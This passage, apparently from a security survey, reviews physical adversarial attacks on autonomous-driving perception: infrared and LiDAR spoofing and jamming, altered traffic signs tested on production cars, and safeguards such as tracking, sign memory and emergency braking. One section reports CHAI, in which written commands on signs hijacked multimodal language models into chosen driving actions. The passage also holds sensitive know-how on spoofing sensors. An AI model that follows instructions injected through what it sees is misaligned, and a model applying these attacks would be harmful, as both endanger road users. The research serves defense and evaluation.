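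This attack depends on the model more than the others in this group. The sensor only makes the pattern invisible to bystanders, and the pattern must still mislead the classifier. Zimmer and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker can send images to the target classifier and see its scores, for example through a debug interface in a vehicle. They also mention that a car owner could watch how the dashboard displays an altered sign, but that reveals far less than scores do.

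The attack also needs a camera without an infrared filter. The researchers argue that many carmakers leave the filter out because it costs money and makes cameras less useful at night. A camera with the filter would not pick up the projected pattern, which people cannot see either. Strong daylight also weakens the pattern because the flashlight's power is fixed. The researchers informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla of their findings.

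### LiDAR across sensor generations

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after *t* seconds indicates an object *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, so a delay of one microsecond means 150 meters. An attacker with a laser of the same wavelength can send pulses that the sensor mistakes for echoes, and can place false points at chosen distances by controlling the pulses' delay.

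*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an attack that adds false points to a LiDAR scan without access to the detector's weights, which earlier work had required. The attack could place at most 200 points and was tested on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. Later equipment could place thousands, according to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024). To form a convincing object, the attacker has to detect the LiDAR's pulses and follow the order in which it scans the scene.

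Newer lidar sensors make it much harder to inject a chosen shape. Some fire at slightly irregular intervals, and some give each pulse a fingerprint that a genuine echo must match. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues compared older and newer sensors in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2024. According to *Navigating Threats*, these features hinder such attacks, but the study also introduced a way to hide objects from newer sensors without synchronizing with them.

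The hiding attack floods the LiDAR's receiver with laser pulses. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the attacker's laser fires much more often than the LiDAR, so nearly every measurement contains false echoes and the real objects disappear among random points. A hiding attack therefore depends less on the sensor's generation than an appearing attack, which depends on it heavily. The same paper cites earlier research in which none of the existing countermeasures could prevent serious failures such as missed pedestrians. Software that works only with the finished points can recover almost nothing once those points are random.

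Most of this research used stationary equipment, so it did not show whether anyone could aim a laser at a passing car. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (NDSS 2025). They hid objects from a test vehicle driving at 60 km/h, using a system that tracked the sensor and aimed automatically. They overcame pulse fingerprinting by using knowledge of the sensor's scan timing. This attack takes far more equipment and skill than one using a heat lamp.

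LiDAR spoofing can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many robots and vehicles track their movement by aligning each LiDAR scan with earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) designed false points that change from scan to scan to distort this alignment. The attack succeeded in cities and indoors, where earlier spoofing often failed because the many real features kept the alignment stable. It exploits a geometric method that these systems share, so the attacker doesn't need to know or guess a neural network. The researchers' defense compares the LiDAR's result with readings from motion sensors that a laser can't reach.

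### Signs with written commands

Because a multimodal language model can read, an attacker can influence it with written words, without manipulating pixels or sensors. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put written commands on signs in the camera's view. They tested GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open one, in three digital tasks and on a robotic vehicle. One task used DriveLM, a driving system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera images and derives an action from the answers.

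The table shows how often the models chose the action the attacker wanted. The DriveLM rows use recorded street scenes, first the ones the researchers used to optimize the signs and then new ones.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, scenes used for optimization | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| DriveLM, new scenes | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
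| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The sign's effect differed between the models by more than the success rates suggest, because InternVL often chose the attacker's action by mistake when no sign was present. In the new scenes, the sign raised the rate of that action by 80 percentage points for GPT-4o and 18 for InternVL. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. This fits an earlier study, *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, in which Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) drew instructions onto images and found that the attack works only on models that are good at recognizing characters and following instructions. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, followed the attacker's instructions 15.8 percent of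 the time. A better model may be easier to attack in this way, unless its developers also train it to ignore instructions from strangers.

The attack takes preparation, although it doesn't require the model's weights or a surrogate. A second language model proposed short phrases, the researchers tried these on the target, and a search program then adjusted the wording and colors together. The wording usually mattered more than the colors. In a drone landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in black and white succeeded 25.5 percent of the time, poorly chosen words in optimized colors 6.3 percent, and well-chosen words in optimized colors 72.8 percent. Burbano and colleagues also assume that the attacker can query the target model and knows its task and its system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer. A carmaker can keep that prompt secret, although it might leak.

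In one robot test, GPT-4o described the obstacle ahead and the danger of a collision, but its output was still to drive on because of the sign. It failed because it gave too much weight to the sign's text, so a sharper camera or a better detector would not have helped.

Burbano and colleagues did not test any production cars. They tested DriveLM, a research system, by having it answer questions about still images, without controlling a vehicle. They ran the drone tests in simulation and the physical tests indoors, using a small robotic car and general-purpose models not adapted to driving. The results are strong evidence that these models follow signs they should ignore, but weak evidence about cars on sale, because many driver assistance systems have no language model that could follow written instructions, and a carmaker that uses one can restrict which text may affect driving.

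### Obstruction without computation

In the summer of 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods, in protest against the spread of these cars in the city. NPR reported that August that a cone could immobilize a Waymo or Cruise robotaxi until someone removed it. The activists had no surrogate model, made no queries and knew nothing about the software.

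Placing a cone on the hood is an attack on availability in NIST's terms, because the aim was to take the car out of service, not to make it misread anything. Stopping may even have been the right response to an unexpected object on the hood and possibly in front of a sensor, so a more accurate model would not necessarily prevent the attack. The attack is also the easiest to notice, because someone has to walk up to a stationary car and leave the cone in plain view, whereas a heat lamp can work from the roadside.

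This is the only case here in which people demonstrably changed the behavior of commercial cars in service. The PaniCar recordings came partly from production cars but were run through public detectors, and the other experiments used separate sensors, research vehicles or an added driver assistance device. Whether a sensor error affects the brakes or steering depends on the rest of the car. A separate literature covers sign attacks on production cars.

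### Knowledge of the sensor and knowledge of the model

By the definitions used here, most of these attackers are black-box, but they differ widely in what they must know about the sensor.

| Attack | Needed about the sensor | Needed about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency lights | Nothing beyond its being a camera | Nothing |
| Pulsed light | Takes exposures in sequence; approximate position | Nothing |
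| Repeated patterns | Two cameras and their rough spacing | Little or nothing |
| Heat | Contrast adjustment, calibration period | Nothing |
| Near-infrared pattern | No infrared filter | Scores from the target |
| LiDAR, false object | Wavelength, scan order, pulse timing | No weights |
| LiDAR, flooding | Wavelength; scan timing for some new sensors | Nothing |
| Written commands | The camera can resolve the text | Task, system prompt, answers to queries |
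| Traffic cone | Nothing | Nothing |

The tuple κ = (D, X, f, w) does not include the middle column. It treats the input features X as known, which is right for an image file sent to a classifier. In a car, the pixels are the output of *s*, which the attacker may know well, roughly or not at all. A complete threat model for a vehicle should therefore list *s* separately from the model.

Attackers can often learn about a sensor more easily than about the model. A manufacturer can keep the model's weights secret, but a camera has a data sheet, and anyone can buy the camera and experiment on it without a car. This knowledge may also stay valid longer, since retraining the model doesn't change the lens or a laser's wavelength. If two carmakers use the same camera with different models, an attack on the camera could affect both. But a new sensor generation can stop an attack that retraining could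 not, as pulse fingerprinting did for some LiDAR spoofing.

Attacks on the sensor usually give only coarse control. Light, heat and laser pulses can flood the scene with noise or make objects fade, but they don't easily turn one speed limit into another. Zimmer and colleagues needed the classifier's scores for that precision. The pedestrian-shaped heat source is an exception that works without scores, because every pedestrian detector has to respond to the shape of a person.

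## From a wrong detection to a wrong action by the car

Several later steps can correct or override a detector's error before it changes what a car does. The tracker may fill in missed detections, or the car may keep a sign in memory after it stops detecting it. Radar or a stored route may contradict the camera. Emergency braking or the driver may also intervene. A black-box attacker can't see this logic, and a surrogate detector downloaded from the internet doesn't contain it, so an attack can transfer perfectly to the target model and still fail to change the car's behavior.

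A test's design determines whether it can reveal such a failure. *AD²* distinguishes open-loop tests, in which the driving software processes recorded data, from closed-loop tests, in which its decisions move the vehicle and so change the next image. An open-loop test can also use live data. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes attacks on driving models that process a real vehicle's sensor data but do not control it. An open-loop test can measure the error in a model's output, but only a closed-loop test can show whether the car stops despite that error.

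### Signs that stay in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues drove production cars past altered signs and suspected that the cars were storing the signs they detected. To check, they showed each car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory, so their memory does not expire after a few seconds. The researchers call this design spatial memorization, because the car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position.

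Keeping a detected sign in memory is sensible, because a speed limit sign still applies when a truck blocks it, and a roadside sign still applies after it leaves the camera's view shortly before the car reaches it. However, a hiding attack can fail if the detector recognizes the sign even once during the approach. An appearing attack benefits, because the car keeps a false sign in memory even if the detector never recognizes it again.

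The test needed only a car, a sign and something to cover the sign with, so a black-box attacker could repeat it and discover this part of the hidden logic fairly easily.

### Success over a whole approach

Papers on sign attacks usually report the share of frames in which the detector was wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced this average with two measures that account for the car's memory of signs. They divide the approach to a sign into *n* memory intervals, each long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it, and pᵢ is the probability that the attack succeeds in interval *i*. A hiding attack succeeds if the car does not store the real sign during that interval, and an appearing attack succeeds if the car stores the false one.

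A hiding attack must succeed in every interval, so its system-level success rate is the product

S_hide = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every interval. The probability of failure in interval *i* is 1 − pᵢ, which gives

S_appear = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If the attack has a 50 percent chance in each of five intervals, the hiding attack succeeds on 0.5⁵ = 3.1 percent of approaches, and the appearing attack on 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9 percent. The usual average would be 50 percent for both.

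The average can mislead even when no randomness is involved. If an approach has two segments, and an attack always works in the far one and never in the near one, the average is again 50 percent. A hiding attack with this profile always fails overall, because the car detects the sign in the near segment, but an appearing attack always succeeds, because the car has already stored the false sign in the far segment.

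Wang, Xie and colleagues used the hiding measure to recalculate the success rates of existing attacks. Three white-box rates fell: one from 56.8 to 6.6 percent, another from 87.1 to 45.1 percent, and the third from 47.5 to 5.2 percent. The average for transfer attacks fell from 39.1 to 12.6 percent. An attacker relying on the old average would expect to hide a sign on about two approaches in five, when the better estimate is one in eight.

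### Why independence matters

The product is correct only if the intervals are independent, meaning that success in one doesn't change the odds in the next. They aren't independent on a real approach, because every interval involves the same print, sunlight and camera, and neighboring frames look almost alike.

Suppose the light is favorable on half of all days, when the attack succeeds in 90 percent of intervals, and unfavorable on the other half, when it succeeds in 10 percent. The average success rate per interval is still 50 percent. But over five intervals, the hiding attack succeeds on about 30 percent of approaches instead of 3.1 percent, almost all of them on days with favorable light. The appearing attack drops from 96.9 percent to about 70 percent. If each attack always succeeded in all five intervals or failed in all five, both would succeed on 50 percent of approaches.

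Positive correlation therefore makes hiding easier and appearing harder than the formulas predict, so the recalculated hiding rates may be too low. But if both attacks have the same interval rates, correlation can't make hiding succeed more often than appearing, because the overall rate for hiding can't exceed the lowest interval rate and the overall rate for appearing can't fall below the highest.

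The length of an interval also matters, because a car may need several detections in a row before it accepts a sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports simulations in which the new attack caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time and the earlier attacks never did. The earlier attacks had still fooled detectors roughly 20 percent of the time in physical tests. At that rate, 50 independent frames would almost certainly contain at least one false detection. If the rate carried over to the simulation, one false frame was evidently not enough to stop the car.

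### Tracking and braking distance

Even a car without spatial memorization has a short memory in its tracker, which largely explains why the simulated cars of Wang, Luo and colleagues stopped at every patched stop sign. The researchers filmed printed signs outdoors from 45 meters down to 4 and measured how often each detector found them in nine distance ranges. They deleted detections in a driving simulator to match those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and conventional controllers.

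The car runs the stop sign only if it is not tracking the sign when it reaches its braking distance, which was about 15 meters at 30 mph (48 km/h). One attack on the detector YOLO v3 worked from far away, but between 15 and 20 meters the detector still found the sign in 90.4 percent of frames, so the tracker was always tracking the sign by the time the car had to brake.

The study's best model-level result, 71.2 percent against YOLO v2, also looks much weaker when compared with the detector's performance on an unaltered sign. The figure is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 meters, YOLO v2 could not detect even the unaltered sign. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged in the same way, was 66.4 percent. Between 10 and 20 meters, it detected the patched sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

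Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car. They concentrated on the distances that matter, from the point where the detector first finds a clean sign to the braking distance. They also sampled each sign size according to how long the sign appears near that size in the image, whereas earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally. A sign of real size *L* at distance *D* appears with size s = fL/D, where *f* is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the time the sign spends near size *s* is proportional to 1/s², so it spends four times as long around 30 pixels as around 60.

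The table shows each attack before and after the redesign. The critical range is the set of distances that the redesign targets.

| Attack | Success over all distances | Success in the critical range | Stop sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches by Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 40–100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 10–100% |

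The ranges in the last column cover different speeds. Violations rose by an average of about 70 percentage points across all the combinations, although each had only ten runs. The attacks on YOLO v5 worked better at higher speeds, because a faster car has to detect the sign from farther away.

The original result of zero violations also depended on how hard the car could brake. At 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, the original FTE attack caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s², but caused violations in 20 percent of runs when it braked at 3.4 m/s². By the formula v²/2a, the gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 meters. With the settings of another driving program, Autoware, the rate was 50 percent. In attacks on pedestrian detection, a patterned T-shirt led to a collision in about 47 percent of runs even before any redesign, and in 82 percent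 afterward.

All these attackers had white-box access to the detector, but they didn't need the car's exact tracker settings. Wang, Luo and colleagues assumed a tracker that is slow to drop objects, so their attack covers a longer stretch of road. An outsider could make the same assumption and estimate the braking distance from the speed limit. Spatial memorization is harder to overcome. A tracker drops an early detection after enough misses, so the attack can still succeed, but a car with spatial memorization keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. The redesigned attacks would probably cause fewer violations on such a car.

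The simulation may also have made the original attacks look too weak. It deleted detections at random, frame by frame, while real misses tend to come in runs. Apollo's tracker drops an object after six misses in a row, and runs of that length are more common when misses are correlated.

### Rules that overrule the model

A steering attack can still fail after a black-box attacker has solved the problem of the unknown model. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a useful test of this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. They attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator, using an attacker who knew the weights of the camera model but nothing about the rest of the program.

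Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs, but those designed to steer it out of its lane failed, even though they misled the models. On a straight road, the patch made TCP, which Sun and colleagues also attacked, aim to the left. The steering command hardly changed, because TCP compares its planned path with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, it ignores the planned path and steers toward the GPS point.

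Wong and colleagues then replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, which is more than any patch could achieve. The car stayed in its lane. When they switched off TCP's rules, the patch succeeded. On another program, NEAT, the patch failed even without the rules, probably because the controller that turns the planned path into steering smoothed out the error. The GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in the simulated town.

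Sun and colleagues did divert cars running TCP, but they used patterns that changed in response to the victim's movements. The patches in this test were fixed, so the two results need not conflict. It is also unclear whether the same GPS rules were active in both experiments.

Stopping may have been easier because the programs had no comparable rule against it. A false stop also looks like caution, so a designer has less reason to override it. A black-box attacker who doesn't know a car's rules would therefore do better to try to stop the car than to steer it.

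Without such rules, a model's error goes almost directly to the wheels. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested this on small robot cars, each with one camera and a network that picks a point on the road to steer toward. Each attack had ten runs, with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack in each. The table gives the main results from one of the two platforms. Steering deviation is the average difference from normal driving, in the car's own steering units.

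| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| Repeated gradient attack | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |
| Steering command replaced | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Frames dropped | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |

Someone standing beside the track can carry out only the projector attack. The others require an attacker who has already broken into the car's software, and the gradient attacks also require the model's weights. The projector caused about as much deviation as the one-step gradient attack.

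The repeated gradient attack is harder to interpret because most of its perturbation was random noise. It began with noise of up to 1 unit per pixel value and then took ten steps of 0.01, so the optimization could move each value by at most 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether any car left its lane or hit something. The cars drove at 1 to 2 meters per second and had no second sensor to check the camera against, so the results are weak evidence about production cars.

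### Emergency braking and the driver

If a false output reaches the controls, emergency braking and the driver may still prevent an accident. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated this with openpilot in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They changed the model's output directly, without printing or rendering any patches. They changed it by amounts that earlier patch attacks had achieved, so every attack had already succeeded at the model level.

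One attack falsified the distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 meters, with the largest error at close range. Another changed the curvature of the planned path by 3 percent, and a third combined the two. The researchers tested the attacks in 360 runs across six traffic situations. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that different safeguards prevented.

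| Safeguard | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, using the falsified data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking, independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver with 2.5-second reaction time | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver, command limits and independent emergency braking | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

Whether the distance attack causes an accident depends mostly on where the emergency brake gets its data. The attack never causes one if the brake has its own sensor, but four out of five accidents still happen if the brake relies on the same falsified output. Both designs exist in production cars, according to Chen and colleagues, and some cars switch emergency braking off while driver assistance is active. An attacker who knows only the camera model can't tell how an approaching car's emergency brake is set up.

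An independent sensor helps much less against a false curve, because emergency braking responds to obstacles ahead and doesn't track the lane. Emergency braking prevented some of these accidents only because the car was also approaching the vehicle in front, and the braking stopped the car before it left the lane.

Adding safeguards sometimes led to more accidents. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2 percent of accidents, but the driver with emergency braking and limits on the car's commands prevented only 51.7 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to emergency braking overriding the driver's steering and braking. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver with command limits but no emergency braking prevented only 38.3 percent.

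The driver's reaction time matters most when the car is leaving its lane. Against the curvature attack, a simulated driver who reacted within 1 second prevented 77.5 percent of accidents, while one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40 percent. The simulated driver followed fixed rules and always noticed the danger, but real drivers may not notice it after a long stretch of uneventful assisted driving.

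The accident rate without safeguards also needs correcting, because Openpilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs with no attack. Ten of those crashes happened when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. Some of the accidents in the attacked runs would therefore have happened without the attack. For the other accidents, the figures give the chance that a safeguard prevents harm once the model has been misled.

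## Tests on production cars from different manufacturers

Driving a production car past altered signs tests an attack against both the unknown model and all the processing that follows it. Researchers have done this since at least 2019, at first with only one car or camera system at a time.

### One car at a time

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues computed altered speed limit signs using small classifiers trained on public photographs of German signs. They expected fewer than 5 percent of the signs to work on a car, so they screened them first. They displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from various distances and angles, and ran a second classifier on the photographs. It misclassified about 100 of the signs in more than 90 percent of the views in which it classified the unaltered sign correctly.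 The researchers chose by hand which of these to print.

On a test track in the Negev desert, the researchers drove one car of an undisclosed make past the printed signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. They recorded the car's sign readings from its internal data network. About 40 percent of the signs fooled the car on almost every lap. Some made it report the speed the researchers had chosen. Others froze its sign recognition for about a minute, which the researchers also counted as a success.

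The screening did not involve the car, so 40 percent is a fair measure of how well preselected signs transferred to it. The rate for altered signs in general is probably much lower, since the screening had already eliminated more than nine in ten candidates. The test provides little evidence about other makes, because only one car drove past these signs.

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how researchers at the security company McAfee used their own classifier to design stickers for a 35 mph sign. Two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X, read the altered sign as 85 mph. The researchers then used fewer and fewer stickers while watching the car's display, until a single short strip of black tape was enough. Their classifier had given them a starting point, but they found this simpler attack, which needed no computed pattern, by querying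 the car.

McAfee also got a car to act on the wrong reading. One Tesla with cruise control on began accelerating toward 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The attack seemed to work only with an early version of the function, and only when the driver double-tapped the lever to switch it on. According to Fortune (2020), carmakers were also adding map data with the correct speed limits, and McAfee's Steve Povolny thought attackers were unlikely to try this before cars were truly autonomous.

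The two Teslas had the same Mobileye camera and chip, so they do not count as independent tests. Mobileye's camera systems were in more than 40 million vehicles at the time. The attack did not appear to fool a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, though McAfee calls that testing very limited. The attack may therefore not have worked even on a newer product from the same supplier.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked a new 2021 car, also unnamed, that could read only speed limit signs. They used YOLO v5 to compute two altered versions of a "40" sign, one meant to hide the sign from the detector and one meant to make the detector read it as anything except 40. The car displayed 40 after passing the plain sign, but not after passing either altered one. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but Wang and colleagues later confirmed with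 Jia's team that it had tried each attack only once.

Morgulis and colleagues also defined success differently from Jia and colleagues. They counted it as a failure when the car did not react to a sign at all, because ignoring a manipulated sign is a reasonable defense, so a perfect hiding attack would score zero. Jia and colleagues counted any display without the 40 as a success, so their figures and the 40 percent from the desert track don't measure the same thing.

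A 2024 study by Sato, Yue and colleagues tested one Tesla model with fake signs made by an image generator, again trying each attack only once. Apart from McAfee's brief test of a newer camera, none of these researchers reported showing the same pattern to two different production systems. Jing and colleagues also tested their lane-marking attack on only one Tesla.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

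Wang and colleagues designed their rooftop test to fill this gap. They chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 by Eykholt and colleagues, SIB by Zhao and colleagues, and FTE by Jia and colleagues. They computed each attack on two surrogate models with different designs, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Both surrogates were trained on COCO photographs for stop signs and on ARTS, a dataset of American road signs, for 25 mph signs.

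The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), one of which they did not test. Car 1 recognizes only stop signs, car 2 recognizes stop signs and speed limits, and cars 3 and 4 recognize only speed limits. With three attacks and two surrogates, these five pairs of car and sign make 30 combinations.

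The researchers drove each car toward the sign from about 50 meters away at 5 mph, the parking structure's speed limit. They ran all tests on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to check that brightness stayed within a narrow range. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. The criterion for speed limits was later because these cars show a new limit only once they are halfway past the sign.

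All the cars recognized the unaltered signs in every run. For each altered sign, the table shows how many of the three runs succeeded, next to the transfer rate from the original paper.

| Attack and surrogate | Published transfer rate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
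| SIB, YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two combinations always worked and 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The published rates average 51.6 percent, and they did not predict which attack would do best. FTE had by far the highest published rate but failed in all 30 of its runs, while RP2 had the lowest and fooled car 2 every time with one of its two surrogates.

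FTE's failure shows that one success on one car was a poor basis for expecting the attack to work on others. It does not refute the result Jia and colleagues got on their unnamed car, because they used a different car and sign and had trained their surrogate on another collection of signs.

### What three runs can establish

Wang and colleagues argue that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination, because all three runs had the same outcome and the variance is therefore zero. Tests that divide by the standard deviation do fail here, but the binomial test, which the researchers also used for their overall result, works without any variance. If an attack has a true success rate *p*, it fails three times in a row with probability (1 − p)³. Setting this to 5 percent gives

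p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%.

At one-sided 95 percent confidence, an attack that fails in all three runs could still work on up to 63 percent of approaches, and one that succeeds in all three could have a true success rate as low as 37 percent.

The results are more informative together. An attack with a 50 percent success rate would fail three times in a row one time in eight, so a few of the 28 failed combinations could be attacks of this kind, but hardly all of them. How far the result generalizes depends on what one counts:

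| Unit | Successes | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one failed combination | 0 of 3 | Up to 63% (one-sided) |
| Runs of one successful combination | 3 of 3 | At least 37% (one-sided) |
| Combinations | 2 of 30 | 1–22% |
| Cars that at least one pattern fooled | 1 of 4 | 1–81% |

The last two rows treat the combinations and cars as random samples, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger. Testing four cars gives almost no information about what share of car models some published pattern could fool.

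Both successes were against car 2's stop sign function. This shows that car 2 has a weakness, but it is only weak evidence that the other cars are less vulnerable. If two successes fell at random among the 30 combinations, both would involve the same car and sign about one time in six.

### Comparing the cars with the published rates

None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the authors. On the original surrogates, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5 percent of the time (63.5 percent in its paper), SIB 84.5 percent (60.5) and FTE 98.7 percent (98.8). Poor reconstruction is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, but the check covered only one of the attack and surrogate combinations used on the cars. RP2's original surrogate was YOLO v2 and SIB's was YOLO v3, so among the patterns shown to the cars, only those made with FTE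 on YOLO v5 came from a combination that had been checked.

The gap between 51.6 and 6.67 percent also overstates how much less effective the attacks were on real cars. The first figure averages over individual camera images, while the second counts only attacks that lasted for a whole approach. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rate of transfer attacks on public detectors for a car that remembers signs, the average was 12.6 percent. That rate would produce about four successes in 30 combinations on average, and two or fewer about a quarter of the time. By this measure, the cars resisted the attacks about as well as public detectors would have with the same memory.

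Driving slowly probably made the hiding attacks harder. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 meters at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a pattern has an 80 percent chance of hiding the sign in each one-second interval, independently of the others, it hides the sign for all of 4 intervals 41 percent of the time, but for all of 22 intervals less than 1 percent of the time. Real intervals are not independent, so the true difference is smaller. Still, a pattern that failed on the roof might work better on a road where the car has only a few seconds to detect the sign.

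The cars were also tested only in sunshine. Rain, dusk and headlights affect both the pattern and the car's ability to read a plain sign, and it is hard to guess which they would degrade more. Keeping the light constant was reasonable because the 42 drives per car already took over two hours, and in a longer session the light would have differed between patterns.

### What "33.2 percent" covers

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results generalize to at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They divided the combined sales of the five brands on their list, about 4.4 million vehicles, by about 13.3 million, the most vehicles that could have had such a system.

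The figure describes the size of the brands. It does not mean that a third of cars can be fooled or that a third are safe. It also includes the fifth brand, which nobody tested. Without that brand, the share falls to 19 percent if the brand is Toyota, the largest of the five, or to as much as 30 percent if it is Mazda, the smallest.

The estimate is also not a lower bound, despite the words "at least". It assumes that every vehicle a brand sold had sign recognition and would behave like the one model the researchers tested. A Toyota pickup may have a different camera, software or supplier from a Camry. The researchers chose a cautious denominator, but that does not make up for an assumption they did not check. The results apply with certainty only to the four car models tested, with the software they had that day.

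### Why memory cannot be the whole explanation

Wang and colleagues describe spatial memorization as a major factor behind the low success rate, because it lets a single detection defeat a hiding attack. But their results don't fit this explanation well. Car 1, the only car without such a memory, did not retain the stop sign in any of the 18 trials of their memory test.

Memory does not appear to have been the main obstacle to the attacks. Car 1, which does not remember signs, displayed the stop sign in all 18 runs with altered signs, while car 2, which does remember them, missed it in 6 of 18. In each of those six runs, car 2's detector must have either missed the altered sign during the entire approach or never detected it long enough to store it.

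The scoring may have made car 1 look more robust than it is. An attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign before passing it, and the paper doesn't specify how long the sign had to stay on the display. Car 1 doesn't remember signs it has detected, so if a brief appearance was enough, an attack could count as a failure even if the car had stopped displaying the sign before reaching it. Even so, its detector must have recognized the altered sign at some point in every run, so none of the six patterns hid the sign from it completely. The simplest explanation is that the patterns transferred badly to that car's model, as often happens when the surrogate and target models differ.

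Maps are an unlikely explanation, because the signs were on the roof only for the test, so no map could have included them. It is less clear why car 2 failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that the car runs an older model because new designs take years to reach production. If a high detection threshold is the reason, car 2 should be harder to fool into detecting a false sign than into missing a real one, but they tested only hiding attacks on the cars.

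### False signs on two makes

A newer test on more than one make used false signs and had the opposite outcome. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* describes DiffSign, an attack by a team that includes two of the researchers from the rooftop test. An image generator produces pictures that should look like logos or graffiti to people but be detected as a traffic sign. The team tested these on two unnamed cars from leading brands, with the picture straight ahead or off to the side, and made ten drives in each setting. A passenger in the back watched the displays. Between drives, the team moved the car away and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory.

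One car displayed a 5 km/h limit and the other a warning for children crossing. The attack succeeded 97 percent of the time overall, failing in about one drive in 30 or 40. The team had computed it on a public detector, without using either car's model.

Part of the difference from the rooftop result comes from the type of attack, because a car that remembers signs has to detect a false one only once for the attack to work. Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of this memory on the two versions of SIB, using stop signs and six public detectors that were not used to compute the patterns. Against a car that remembers signs, the hiding version would succeed on 12.4 percent of approaches and the appearing version on 64.2 percent.

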